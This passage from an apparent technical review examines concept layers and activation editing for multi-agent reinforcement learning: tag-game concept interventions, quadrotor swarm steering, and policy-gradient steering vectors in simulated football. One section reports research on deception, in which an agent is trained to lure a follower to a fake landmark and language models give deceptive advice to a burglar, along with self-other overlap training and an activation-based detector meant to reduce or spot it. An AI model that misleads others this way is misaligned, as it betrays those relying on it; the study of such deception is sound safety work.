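The researchers also forced concepts to chosen values, true or not, to see how the simulated defenders would react. Over 1,000 episodes of 2v2, forcing Range to "in range" made an agent much more likely to try to tag. Forcing both defenders to have the same Target lowered the win rate, presumably because it left the other attacker free. In 3v3, forcing Strategy to "left" or "right" moved the defending team towards that side. These tests show that the policy uses the concepts roughly as their names suggest. Forcing values can also help measure how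 much teammates rely on each other.

### Making an agent represent itself and others alike

A designer can also shape activations without naming any entry. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce deception by training a network to produce similar activations for inputs about itself and inputs about someone else. The method was inspired by studies of empathy, in which people's brains respond similarly to their own experiences and to those of others.

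The reinforcement learning experiment used two simulated agents, blue and red, and two landmarks, a goal and a fake. Both agents earned reward for approaching the goal. Only the blue agent could tell the landmarks apart, so the red agent learned to follow it. The red agent got stuck if it reached the fake landmark.

The researchers trained a deceptive blue agent by also rewarding it when the red agent was near the fake landmark. It learned to head for the fake landmark first when the red agent was following, then go to the goal. An honest blue agent, trained without that incentive, went straight to the goal. Each took 40,000 episodes to train.

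They then fine-tuned the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes. Whenever the red agent was out of the blue agent's view, they ran the blue agent's network twice. One run used the actual observation and gave the "self" activations, A_self. The other used the same observation with the red agent inserted into view and gave the "other" activations, A_other. Each set consisted of 128 numbers, 64 from each of the network's two hidden layers. The added loss was

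L = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v, v₀),

where MSE is the mean squared difference, v is the agent's current velocity and v₀ is the velocity that the original deceptive agent would have chosen from the same observation. The velocity term keeps the agent competent while the other term pulls the activations together. The reward for deception stayed in place throughout.

The researchers counted an action as deceptive if the red agent was in view, the blue agent was moving towards the fake landmark faster than a threshold, and the two landmarks lay in sufficiently different directions. They repeated the count for a range of thresholds, using eight random seeds. At most thresholds, the fine-tuned agent took fewer deceptive actions than the deceptive agent, and its overall pattern was closer to the honest agent's.

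This probably worked because the loss pushes the blue agent to move as if it were alone, and a lone agent gains nothing from a detour to the fake landmark. The agent's velocity depends only on the activations of the second hidden layer, so if those are the same whether or not the red agent is in view, the velocity must be the same too. In this game, an agent that ignores its partner behaves honestly, but in the corridor and intersection tasks described earlier, an agent that ignored the others would crash into them.

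A useful control would hide the red agent from the blue agent's observations without changing the network. If that removed the deception equally well, the training would have added little. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that some distinctions between self and other are necessary, and they included the velocity term partly to preserve them. But in this experiment the term applied to observations without the red agent, so it did not directly protect useful responses to a visible partner.

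They also tested whether they could identify the deceptive agent from the similarity of the two sets of activations. The honest agent had the higher average similarity, and classifying agents on that basis was 94% accurate with 100–500 episodes per seed and 100% accurate with more. The largest test used 1,500 seeds, but the paper describes only one deceptive and one honest agent, so the result mainly shows that these two networks were easy to tell apart. An honest agent that slowed down to let its partner catch up would also respond strongly to that partner and might look deceptive by this measure.

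The same paper applied the method to three language models, using a scenario in which a burglar called Bob asks which room holds an expensive item. Fine-tuning matched the activations for prompts about recommending a room to Bob with those for prompts about recommending one to "yourself". Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to about 17% in the smallest model, and from 100% to about 9% and 3% in the other two. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 250 test questions each. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect.

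The fine-tuned models also deceived less when the researchers changed the names and wording. In a treasure-hunt scenario, the two larger models stopped deceiving entirely, but the smallest still deceived 99.7% of the time. As in the game with landmarks, the training target matches the honest answer, because a model that gives Bob the advice it would give itself names the right room.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, criticise the method as "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which represent others. In the landmark game, the researchers defined which were which by choosing the observations. This would be harder in a team of ten, where one observation may include several partners.

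Kuhn and colleagues propose using one agent's trained networks as a starting point for inferring another agent's policy. They tested this on a 15-by-15 grid, where their system learned to imitate an agent while a decoy moved at random nearby. The work has not yet produced an agent that treats others differently. No one appears to have repeated the landmark experiment with other games or trained agents.

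### Concepts that nobody has labelled

More recent work tries to avoid the need for labels. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts a concept layer inside each agent's value function, the part of the network that estimates how good each action is. The concepts start without meanings. Extra losses train them to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation and, when combined across the team, the full state of the game.

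The method did well against established methods in a foraging game and in battles from the video game StarCraft, with five training runs per result. On one of the hardest battles, it won more than 90% of its games. But on complex maps, it did far worse with eight concepts per agent than with 24.

Sun and colleagues mention editing as an attraction of concept layers, but their main experiments only inspect the concepts. In one battle, a rise in "Concept 9" coincided with a counter-attack, and the researchers linked it to a particular enemy unit. That meaning held only for that training run, so anyone editing the concepts would have to work out their meanings again after each new run. The agents also pool their concepts into a shared summary of the situation, which affects how each agent values its actions. An edit to one agent's concepts would therefore directly change its teammates' action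 values, before any agent had acted.

The position of the concept layer also matters. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) puts it in the mixer, a network that combines the agents' value estimates into one estimate for the team. Each concept has one vector for when it is present and another for when it is absent, and the network blends them according to the predicted probability that the concept is present. If the network predicts 0.1 for a concept that is present, an expert can set the probability to 1. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the network gets used to them. This precaution would also suit concept policy models.

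Ge and colleagues report higher win rates than earlier methods on several StarCraft maps, but they do not measure the effect of correcting a concept. After training, overwriting a concept in the mixer would change the estimate of how well the team is doing but not the agents' actions, because the mixer is used only during training and the trained agents choose actions from their own value estimates.

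The clearest test of editing unlabelled concepts involves only one agent. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) took a network trained to play Go on a seven-by-seven board, sorted its activations into 64 clusters and trained a new policy whose only input was the number of the current cluster. Replacing that number with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials.

This shows that the policy depends on the clusters, which is unsurprising since they are its only input, but not that anyone could use them to produce a particular style of play. The clusters also changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the sorting with different random seeds. The same procedure failed on the video game Breakout, where the new policy played no better than chance.

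### What has to be decided in advance

Labelled concepts are easier to edit because people know what they mean, but someone has to choose them before training. In the tag game, that choice largely determined the outcome, and a designer would have had trouble predicting which concepts mattered. A hard model trained with only Orientation and Position won 80% of its simulated 2v2 games, almost as many as with all five concepts, while one trained without those two won 23%. The concepts that sound most strategic contributed least in simulation, but on real robots, leaving Strategy out of the corrections led to seven fewer wins in 20 games.

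Labels are easy to obtain when a simulator provides the true state of the world, but harder to obtain for a team trained on recordings or for a concept such as an opponent's intentions. Corrections also need a reliable source, and both the tag game experiments and Tucker and colleagues' tests used only true corrections.

The other drawback is the need for new training. Zabounidis and colleagues trained each of their models from scratch for 10 million time steps, and a team that already works well under a frozen policy would have to learn its task again to get a concept layer. Self-other overlap training can start from an existing policy and took 30 minutes on a laptop-class computer, compared with 80 minutes for the original agent. But it still changes the weights, so the team's behaviour needs testing again, and it gives an operator no named value to correct while the agents are running.

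## How can activation editing steer a team of robots?

Two methods steer teams of quadrotors (four-rotor drones) without changing the weights of the policy that flies them. Latent Activation Editing, from 2025, makes the robots react sooner to a possible collision. Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing, from 2026, gives them behaviour that the policy never learned, such as flying in formation. The same laboratory developed both methods and tested them on the same kind of policy, so the evidence for robot teams comes from essentially one system.

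### The quadrotors and their policy

In *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulated room, 10 metres in each direction, with columns as obstacles. In the standard test, eight quadrotors fly to their goals, each running its own copy of the policy. The policy receives 40 numbers at every step. Nineteen describe the robot's height, velocity, orientation, rotation and position relative to its goal. Another 12 give the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and the other nine are distances to the closest obstacle, measured from a three-by-three grid of points around the robot. The policy outputs a thrust for each of the four rotors.

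The simulator, described in *QuadSwarm* (Huang, Batra and colleagues, 2023), runs at 100 control steps per second. An episode lasts 15 seconds, or 1,500 steps.

The reward penalises distance from the goal, collisions, near misses, fast spinning and wasted thrust. Since a collision lasts only a step or two of a long episode, Huang and colleagues saved the situation from 1.5 seconds before each collision and replayed it during training. Without this replay, the share of robots that collided rose from 5% to 12%.

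The policy uses three small networks to encode the robot's own state, its neighbours and the obstacles. An attention mechanism then adjusts the neighbour and obstacle encodings according to which matters more at that moment. The three encodings together form an activation of 30 numbers, probably ten from each, since the version that Huang and colleagues built for real robots uses ten numbers per encoding. Both methods edit this activation, where all the information first comes together but each kind still has its own entries.

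### Making a robot react sooner to danger

Latent Activation Editing is based on the hypothesis that a robot will avoid more collisions if its activations represent the danger as closer than it is. Das and colleagues implement this in four steps.

1. Fly the frozen policy in simulation and record its activations. Label an activation unsafe if a collision follows within 250 steps, or 2.5 seconds.
2. Train a classifier to predict that label from a single activation.
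3. Train a second network, the predictor, only on flights that included a collision. It takes the last three activations and predicts the one ten steps later, or the one at the moment of impact if that comes sooner.
4. In flight, once the classifier has flagged three steps in a row, replace the neighbour and obstacle parts of the activation with the prediction. Return to the original activation as soon as the classifier no longer flags danger.

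A robot approaching a column at one metre per second would respond roughly as if the column were 10 centimetres closer. The predictor was trained only on flights that went wrong, so it forecasts as if the robot will crash. The forecast is useful if it makes the robot swerve and avoid the crash.

Each robot does all this using its own activations, with no extra sensors or messages. The classifier was about 98% accurate, so the activations already contained most of the information needed to anticipate a collision, but the frozen policy did not fully use it.

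To test the method, Das and colleagues collected 2,600 starting configurations in which the unedited policy had at least one collision. They removed the random noise from the simulator so that each flight repeated exactly, then flew every configuration again with editing. Total collisions fell from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 of the flights (84%) had no collisions.

The share of robots that reached their goals without colliding rose much less, from 58% to 64%. Of the 20,800 robots in the 2,600 flights, about 7,500 still failed with editing. The remaining 583 collisions involved at most two robots each, so they account for at most 1,166 of those failures. Over 6,000 robots must therefore have avoided collisions but still not reached their goals.

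### How much of the improvement comes from the predictor?

Choosing only configurations that ended in a crash makes any edit look better. If a flight repeats exactly unless something is changed, almost any disturbance will send some of the robots on a different path that misses the obstacle they would have hit. The other edits that Das and colleagues tried roughly indicate how large this effect might be.

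| Edit to flagged activations | Total collisions | Collision-free flights | Robots that reached their goals safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 58% |
| Compress and restore (UMAP) | 3,766 | 491 | 59% |
| Compress and restore (Barlow Twins) | 3,355 | 919 | 61% |
| Compress and restore (plain autoencoder) | 37,749 | 215 | 59% |
| Steer entries of a sparse autoencoder | 2,896 | 1,320 | 62% |
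| Look up a similar activation from nearer a crash | 2,678 | 1,307 | 61% |
| Predict with a transformer | 612 | 2,062 | 63% |
| Predict with a recurrent network | 583 | 2,175 | 64% |

The three compression methods were meant to pull an unsafe activation back towards safe ones, which is nearly the opposite of exaggerating the danger. Two of them still reduced collisions, and Barlow Twins made 35% of the flights collision-free. Some of the improvement in every row may therefore come from disturbing flights that would otherwise have crashed. Testing random edits of the same size would show how much.

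The predictors did far better than this, however, and the lookup method also supports the hypothesis. It has no predictor and instead retrieves a recorded activation from a flight that was closer to a crash, yet half of its flights avoided collisions. Das and colleagues also restored the simulator's noise and flew the same configurations ten times each. The improvement persisted, which is reassuring because the unedited policy was no longer certain to crash.

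Total collisions can be a misleading measure. With the plain autoencoder, the total was almost seven times the original, but slightly more robots reached their goals safely, so a few robots must have collided many times. The number of collision-free flights is less sensitive to repeated collisions.

The test also left out configurations in which the unedited policy was already safe, where editing could only do harm. Das and colleagues report that editing rarely starts in such flights. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on them, and editing starts only after three warnings in a row, which filters out isolated errors. But an episode produces 12,000 activations across eight robots, so if that accuracy applies to single steps, the classifier would raise about 84 false alarms per episode. Neighbouring steps have similar activations, so false alarms are likely to come in runs.

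### Edits that made the robots crash

Small changes to the method had large effects. When Das and colleagues let the predictor replace all 30 numbers, including those for the robot's own motion, the result was the 67,951 collisions mentioned earlier, or 26 per flight, and only 128 flights were collision-free. Editing a later layer was even worse. That layer has already mixed the robot's own motion with everything else, so the edit can't leave the motion out.

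This is probably because a quadrotor must constantly correct its tilt and speed to stay in the air. If an edited activation represents a level robot as tilting, the later layers will correct a tilt that does not exist. By contrast, an error about the distance to a column causes only an early or unnecessary turn.

The predictor also can't forecast too far ahead. Predicting ten steps ahead gave the best result, and predicting five was somewhat worse, with 1,931 collision-free flights. Predicting 30 steps ahead, which is only three-tenths of a second, resulted in 60,547 collisions. Long forecasts drift away from activations that the frozen layers can handle.

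The results were less sensitive to the classifier's warning time. With half a second of warning, 1,124 collisions remained, and with one second, 714. Between 1.5 and 3 seconds, the results hardly changed. The totals exactly match those of the main result, so Das and colleagues appear to have chosen these settings on the same 2,600 configurations. The choice of warning time can't have changed the main result much, but the prediction length had a steep effect, which suggests that anyone using another robot would need to tune that length again.

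### Choosing a new edit at every step

Latent Activation Editing has one use, making the robots more cautious. Das and colleagues wanted to produce any behaviour an operator might ask for, so in Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing they trained a second policy to choose the edits.

The first stage trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from ordinary flights to convert the 30-number activation h into a sparse vector ℓ. This stage does not depend on the behaviour the operator wants.

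They then selected the entries to edit. For each entry j, they calculated its correlation ρ with some measure of the behaviour, such as speed, on several separate groups of flights. The score was

Sⱼ = mean|ρⱼ| − std|ρⱼ|,

where the mean and standard deviation run over the groups. The second term favours entries whose correlation is consistent. An entry with correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, while one with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has the same average but scores only about 0.17. The entries with the highest scores became the editable set, and the rest stayed as they were.

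Each selected entry then undergoes an affine edit:

ℓ′ⱼ = mⱼℓⱼ + cⱼ.

In the experiments, the multiplier m could range from 0.5 to 10 and the offset c from −0.1 to 0.1. The decoder D is linear, so the edited activation works out as

h′ = D(ℓ) + Σⱼ [(mⱼ − 1)ℓⱼ + cⱼ] dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the fixed direction that entry j contributes to the activation. In other words, the method adds several steering vectors at once and resets the strength of each at every step.

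The second policy, called the steering policy, chooses m and c. It observes the selected entries, some of its recent edits and information about the task. Das and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in the simulator while keeping the original policy and the autoencoder frozen. Its reward combines progress on the task with heavy penalties for contact, averaged over the eight robots. Each robot runs the same steering policy on its own observations.

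Training the steering policy also avoids the earlier problem with probes, where an entry that predicts a behaviour may not control it. The correlations only narrow the choice of entries to edit. The steering policy then learns by trial and error which edits have a useful effect, since editing an entry that the later layers ignore does not increase its reward.

### Velocity, formation and cameras

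Das and colleagues trained a separate steering policy for each of three tasks.

In the velocity task, each robot had to follow a sequence of speeds and directions on the way to its goal. A conventional planner produced the sequence, and a safety filter adjusted it to avoid the obstacles.

In the formation task, the eight robots formed two groups of four, and each group had to fly as a square with sides of half a metre. The error compares the six distances between the four robots with those of a perfect square. With the distances sorted from shortest to longest, and s as the desired side,

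E = (1/6) [Σ |d₁…₄ − s|/s + Σ |d₅…₆ − √2·s|/(√2·s)].

The four shortest distances should equal the side and the two longest should equal the diagonal. A square that is 10% too large has an error of 0.1.

The camera task added three surveillance cameras that were absent from the original training, each covering a radius of 2.5 metres. The robots had to reach their goals while staying out of view as much as possible. The exposure score adds one for every step in which a camera can see a robot.

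The table compares closed-loop affine editing with no editing and with three simpler edits. Each result is based on 1,000 episodes. The last column gives the percentage of episodes without a collision in the velocity, formation and camera tasks, in that order.

| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Formation error | Camera exposure | Collision-free episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.280 | 3,597 | 99.0, 99.5, 99.1 |
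| Fixed vector from one autoencoder entry | 0.305 | 0.466 | not tested | 99.0, 22.3 |
| Probe edit | 0.294 | 0.315 | not tested | 99.0, 95.8 |
| Multipliers only | 0.318 | 0.276 | 3,453 | 98.8, 99.2, 97.0 |
| Multipliers and offsets | 0.085 | 0.086 | 1,151 | 98.7, 98.5, 95.5 |

Steering reduced the average error in the sides of the squares from about 14 centimetres to about 4. The unedited policy's error was already modest for one with no training in formation flying. In both flights the paper illustrates, the goals form a square, so robots that simply reach their goals end up in formation. The steering policy's contribution is to keep them in a square on the way there.

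Camera exposure fell from about 4.5 seconds per robot to 1.4 seconds, counting each camera separately. Where the robots could go around the cameras, they did so or crossed the exposed area quickly. In one densely watched layout, exposure dropped to zero, but some robots stopped short of their goals.

Editing increased collisions most in this task, from 9 to 45 episodes in 1,000, which is too large a rise to put down to chance. Episodes with a collision rose from 5 to 15 in the formation task and from 10 to 13 in the velocity task, where the difference could easily be chance. The conditions were also easier than in the 2025 tests, since the unedited policy flew about 99% of episodes without a collision. The results show that editing mostly preserves safety where the original policy is already safe.

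### Which parts of the method matter?

Fixed vectors and probe edits did poorly, but they were at a disadvantage. A fixed vector contains no information about the target speed, so it cannot follow a target that changes. The probe edit does adapt to the situation, making the smallest change that moves a linear probe's output to the desired value. Neither method has a trained steering policy, and Das and colleagues adapted both from work on single robots. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of these differences.

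The version with multipliers alone is more informative, because it had the same selected entries and the same kind of training. It did little better than no editing in every task. Most of the autoencoder's entries are at or near zero at any moment, so only an offset can switch them on. The offsets are small, at most 0.1, but the robot receives them up to 100 times a second, and the effects on its movement accumulate.

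Steering also worked less well without the autoencoder and the selection step. The steering policy then had to choose a multiplier and an offset for each of the 30 numbers in the original activation. Only 66.6% of episodes were collision-free, and 13% of robots reached their goals safely. The paper reports 0.797 for both this version's formation error and its distance from the goal, which is probably a mistake, so the collision and success rates are better evidence.

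In the 2025 results, by contrast, sparse autoencoders worked much less well than the predictor. The researchers chose which entries to steer and applied standard adjustments, and the outcome varied widely with the settings. Some of the chosen entries may also have carried information about the robot's own motion. The 2026 method's edits can affect that information too, because the autoencoder covers the whole activation, but the steering policy learned to make them without losing control. The earlier advice to leave information about a robot's own motion unedited therefore seems to apply to edits that have not been trained in flight.

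A reinforcement learning policy explores by sampling its actions, here the multipliers and offsets, from a probability distribution, and training was sensitive to the choice of distribution. Das and colleagues used a Beta distribution, which has an upper and a lower limit. With a Gaussian distribution, which has no limits, only 2.6% of episodes were collision-free. When they squashed the Gaussian's output to fit within limits, no episodes were collision-free, so limiting each edit is clearly not enough to make flight stable. The squashed Gaussian tends to pick values near the extremes, and a multiplier of ten, though permitted, can still be a drastic change.

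The published learning curves come from representative training runs, and the 1,000 episodes measure how much results vary between flights with a single trained steering policy. Neither gives much evidence of how often training would succeed if repeated from scratch.

Independent evidence that feedback helps comes from a single robot arm. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a simulated arm whose network turns images and written instructions into movements. They picked ten neurons associated with words for motion and set their activations with a formula that engineers have long used in thermostats and motors:

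α = K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δe.

Here e is the gap between the desired and actual values of a quantity such as the arm's height. The second term grows while the gap persists, and the third responds to how fast the gap is changing. Each constant K sets the weight of its term.

The unsteered arm completed 71% of its tasks. Strong fixed edits reduced that to as little as 1.8%, while the formula kept it close to the original level. In one task, the arm had to put a mug in a microwave. The unsteered arm moved too low to place it properly, and a fixed edit raised the arm so much that it hit the top of the microwave. With a controller that Babu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, the arm cleared the edge and closed the door. Across all tasks, the arm completed 74% when this controller steered its height and 76% when it steered its speed.

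The formula involves no learning, so most of the protection comes from measuring the error and adjusting the edit. Training adds a few percentage points in this case, but it might add more in a team, where a robot may need to leave its place in the square briefly to let a teammate get around a column.

### On real quadrotors

Both methods ran on the Crazyflie 2.1, a quadrotor about 10 centimetres across with a 168-megahertz processor and 192 kilobytes of memory. Latent Activation Editing's classifier and predictor have about 9,000 weights in total and add less than a millisecond to each step. Huang and colleagues' policy for the same robot has 1,820 weights. If Latent Activation Editing edits this policy, as the 30-number activation suggests, the classifier and predictor together are about five times the policy's size.

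Das and colleagues trained everything in simulation and made no adjustments for the real robots. They tested Latent Activation Editing on one quadrotor flying past obstacles, four crossing paths from two sides, and four swapping places from all sides. In the last test, three of the four hit obstacles without editing and none did with it. They tested the 2026 method only on formation flying, again with four quadrotors. The unedited robots split up around an obstacle in the middle, while the edited ones stayed together.

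Neither paper gives the number of real flights or a collision rate for them. The flights show that the methods can run on very small computers and work outside a simulator, but not how reliably. The robots estimated their own positions on board and sent them to one another by radio, but the researchers gave them the positions of the obstacles in advance.

No one has proved that the edited robots will avoid collisions, which Das and colleagues list as a limitation of the 2026 method. The original policy has no such guarantee either. Conventional controllers can guarantee collision avoidance if the robot has accurate information about its surroundings. At each step, they solve a small optimisation problem that rules out any acceleration that would lead to a collision.

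Huang and colleagues compared their learned policy with a controller of this type in simulation. With the conventional controller, 99% of robots reached their goals safely, compared with 97% for the learned policy. But the conventional controller took longer routes, averaging 7.1 metres instead of 5.3, needed 21 milliseconds per decision instead of 5, and did worse when the gaps between obstacles were very narrow. An operator could place such a safety filter after an edited policy, so that the edits set the behaviour and the filter blocks dangerous commands, though this would require extra computation.

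### Is the steering policy a new controller?

Latent Activation Editing adds no information in flight, because its classifier and predictor receive only activations that the frozen policy has already computed. The edit changes how strongly the robot reacts to what it has observed, so it is reasonable to call the result a modified version of the old policy.

The 2026 method is harder to classify, because the steering policy has inputs that the frozen policy lacks. For formation flying, it receives the distances, relative positions and velocities of all three teammates, while the frozen policy receives data on two neighbours, which may belong to the other group. For the camera task, it receives nine distances to the edges of the watched areas. For velocity, it receives the difference between the robot's current speed and the speed that the planner wants. If k stands for this extra information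 and S for the steering policy, the whole system is

(m, c) = S(ℓ, k), a = G(D(mℓ + c)),

where only the selected entries change. The action now depends on k, which the frozen policy could never take into account by itself.

The frozen policy had no way to detect cameras, so the camera result is not evidence that it had a hidden ability to avoid them. Das and colleagues recognised this, and chose which entries to edit by looking for correlations with sideways movement, turning and clearance from obstacles. The decision to avoid a camera comes from the steering policy, which carries it out using flying skills that the frozen policy already had.

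Those skills help the steering policy, which never has to learn how to keep a quadrotor in the air because the frozen layers still compute the rotor thrusts. A policy trained from scratch on the formation task for the same number of steps failed completely. Extra information is also not enough, since the version that used only multipliers had the same task but failed because it could not make the changes it needed. The steering policy is best described as a new controller that sets where and how fast to fly, while the original controller still does the flying.

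Activations may not be the best place to connect the two. A second policy with the same inputs, reward and training could correct the rotor thrusts directly. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the information and training rather than from the editing. The second policy could also leave the network alone and move the goal that each robot receives, leading the robot around a camera one point at a time. The original policy can follow a moving goal to some extent. When Huang and colleagues had eight robots chase one, which the robots had not done in training, 83% succeeded over 20 episodes. Moving the goal needs no access to the network's activations, but it gives less control over how fast a robot flies between points.

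## Can one fixed vector change how a team plays against an opponent?

The quadrotor teams needed a second trained policy to choose every edit. A fixed steering vector is much simpler because it is computed once, and the network then adds it at the same strength at every step for every player. Fixed vectors barely helped the quadrotors. In simulated football, Poupart and colleagues used one that got a team that rarely passed to complete about five times as many passes, but most of their other attempts to change how teams play had no clear effect.

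### Why comparing examples fails at a fork

The usual way to find a steering vector is to compare examples. An engineer collects activations from cases where the agent did what the engineer wants and from cases where it did not, then subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h in desired examples) − mean(h in undesired examples).

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used this approach to steer a language model. The approach works better for some behaviours than others. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it works best when the difference between the two examples in each pair points in roughly the same direction for all pairs, and the two groups of examples lie far apart along v.

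Suppose an agent at a fork goes up half the time and down half the time. If its policy has no memory, its activation h depends only on the current observation, which is the same in both cases. The cases differ only once the agent samples an action from the probabilities. The average activation before going up therefore equals the average before going down, so their difference is v = h − h = 0.

Averaging activations over the whole route doesn't solve the problem. Poupart and colleagues tested steering on a small grid where the agent starts in the middle of the left side and the goal is in the middle of the right side. One route goes along the top (up, right, right, down) and the other along the bottom (down, right, right, up). After the fork, the activations on the two routes differ mainly because the agent is in different places. The top route ends with a move down and the bottom route with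 a move up, so adding the top average minus the bottom average at the fork could even push the agent down.

Memory can help if the agent chooses a route before it moves. When Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent stand still for five steps, their probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately, so its activations already contained much of the plan. Comparing averages could detect such a plan, but not a choice that the agent makes only by sampling, whether or not it has memory.

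Even a non-zero difference may have no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that language models represent but contrastive vectors cannot steer, because moving along the direction that separates the examples does not change the output.

More elaborate comparisons have the same weakness at a fork. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, raised the average success rate of several robot policies by more than 20 percentage points in simulation. Their method measures how much activations vary in each direction during successes and failures. It then multiplies the activation by a matrix that favours directions prominent in the successes but not in the failures:

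h′ = [(1 − β)I + βC]h,

where C is that matrix, I leaves the activation unchanged and β sets the strength. Robots often fail because something has visibly gone wrong, such as a gripper in a bad position, and their activations can reflect this. At a fork, however, the two groups of activations are identical. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would produce the same C, so the edit cannot favour the route that someone wants.

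### Deriving a vector from rewards

Policy Gradient Steering uses the agent's actions as well as its activations. An engineer chooses a temporary reward, such as +1 for reaching the goal by the top route and −1 for reaching it by the bottom route. The method then estimates which small change to the activations would raise that reward fastest.

To derive it, suppose the network adds the same small vector δ to its activation at every step. The probability of an entire episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. Only the action probabilities depend directly on δ. Differentiating the expected total reward R therefore gives, at δ = 0,

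∇E[R] = E[R Σₜ ∇ₕ ln π(aₜ|hₜ)].

The term ∇ₕ ln π(aₜ|hₜ) is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the log probability of the action the agent took. The vector should make that action more likely if a high reward followed and less likely if a low reward followed.

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the practical version uses Rₜ, the return from step t onwards:

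v = average of (Rₜ − b) ∇ₕ ln π(aₜ|hₜ).

Here b is a baseline, such as the average return in the recorded episodes. Subtracting a constant does not change the expected value of the estimate, because the gradients of the log probabilities average to zero over the agent's own choices, but it can make the estimate less noisy when there are only a few episodes.

At the fork, let the scores for up and down be w_up·h and w_down·h, with both actions equally likely. The gradient of the log probability of an action is its own weight vector minus the average weight vector. For up this gives

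w_up − (w_up + w_down)/2 = (w_up − w_down)/2,

and for down it gives the same vector with the opposite sign. The return is +1 after up and −1 after down, so both cases contribute the same amount:

v = ½·(+1)·(w_up − w_down)/2 + ½·(−1)·(w_down − w_up)/2 = (w_up − w_down)/2.

The vector v is zero only if the two actions have identical weights. Otherwise, adding any positive multiple of v raises the score for up relative to the score for down. The contrastive method failed here because it compared the activations, which were the same, while this method compares how changing them would affect each action's score.

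Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same calculation to update a network's weights, but here it is applied to an added vector. Others have trained such vectors over many rounds. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze the weights of language models and trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning. One small model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 0.6% to 73.8%. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained vectors in the same way for an image generator, and the vectors raised the reward more than ordinary reinforcement learning had. Fixed vectors can therefore have large effects, at least in big pretrained networks.

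Poupart and colleagues need only one gradient estimate from a fixed batch of episodes. In the grid, up to ten updates on the same batch made almost no difference. Sinii and colleagues instead collected new attempts after each update, which lets the vector adapt to the situations the edited model encounters.

### Setting the strength

The derivation gives a direction but not a strength. Poupart and colleagues set the strength from the policy-change budget ε, using the formula α = √(2ε/s) from the first section. The sensitivity s is vᵀFv, where the Fisher matrix F describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in the activation. If g stands for the gradient of the log probability of a sampled action, then vᵀFv is the average of (v·g)². The strength is therefore

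α = √(2ε / vᵀFv).

With ε = 0.1 and vᵀFv = 0.05, the strength is √(0.2/0.05) = 2. The original length of v does not matter, because doubling v makes vᵀFv four times as large and halves α. At the even fork, a budget of 0.1 changes the probabilities from 50:50 to about 71:29, with an actual divergence of 0.097.

The budget is an average over many states, so a vector may cause a large change at one important decision and small changes elsewhere. The formula also doesn't predict whether a given amount of change will help. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added fixed vectors, derived from the effects of earlier reinforcement learning, to a robot policy. On one set of tasks, half strength raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.2%, and double strength lowered it to 73.2%. On another set, double strength worked best.

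### The two-route grid

In the grid, the agent originally took the top route with probability 0.43. Policy Gradient Steering raised this to 0.82. Three existing steering methods, including COAST, reached only 0.41 to 0.49, as the fork argument predicts.

The researchers also fitted vectors to one demonstration of each route and published the resulting action probabilities for every square, averaged over five fits. At the start, the probability of going up rose from 0.42 to 0.73, and the probability of going down fell from 0.54 to 0.19. These changes amount to a divergence of about 0.3 at the fork.

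The same vector also has unwanted effects. In the top right square, where the agent has to move down to reach the goal, the probability of moving down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, while the probability of trying to move up rose from 0.05 to 0.19. In this small grid, a wrong move near the goal does little more than delay the agent, but in a football match it could lose the team the ball.

Fitting the vector to more episodes did not reliably improve it. With between 4 and 64 episodes, the average probability of taking the top route ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Editing both hidden layers gave about 0.86, compared with about 0.8 for either layer alone.

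### Making a football team pass more

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simulator used in the team experiments. A match lasts 3,000 steps, and at each step a player chooses one of 19 actions, including short, long and high passes. The standard reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one.

The teams come from *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The ten outfield players share the weights of one network, which has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and no memory. Each player observes the whole pitch, including the positions, directions and speeds of the players and the ball. A player who could either pass or dribble therefore faces the same kind of choice as the agent in the grid.

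Poupart and colleagues used four frozen teams with different styles:

- The pressing team learned to win the ball quickly. According to *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, its extra reward penalised players for being far from the ball.
- The offensive passers trained against the pressing team and learned to pass their way out of trouble.
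- The defensive passers first trained to exploit the weaknesses of the leading team in a league of policies.
- The flank team was a leading team in such a league, trained to beat every other policy in it.

The main experiment added one vector, fitted to reward completed passes, to every player in the pressing team. The team then played against a copy of itself. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five matches not used for fitting.

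| | No vector | Random vector | Passing vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted passes | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 17.8 ± 11.5 | 64.0 ± 31.0 |
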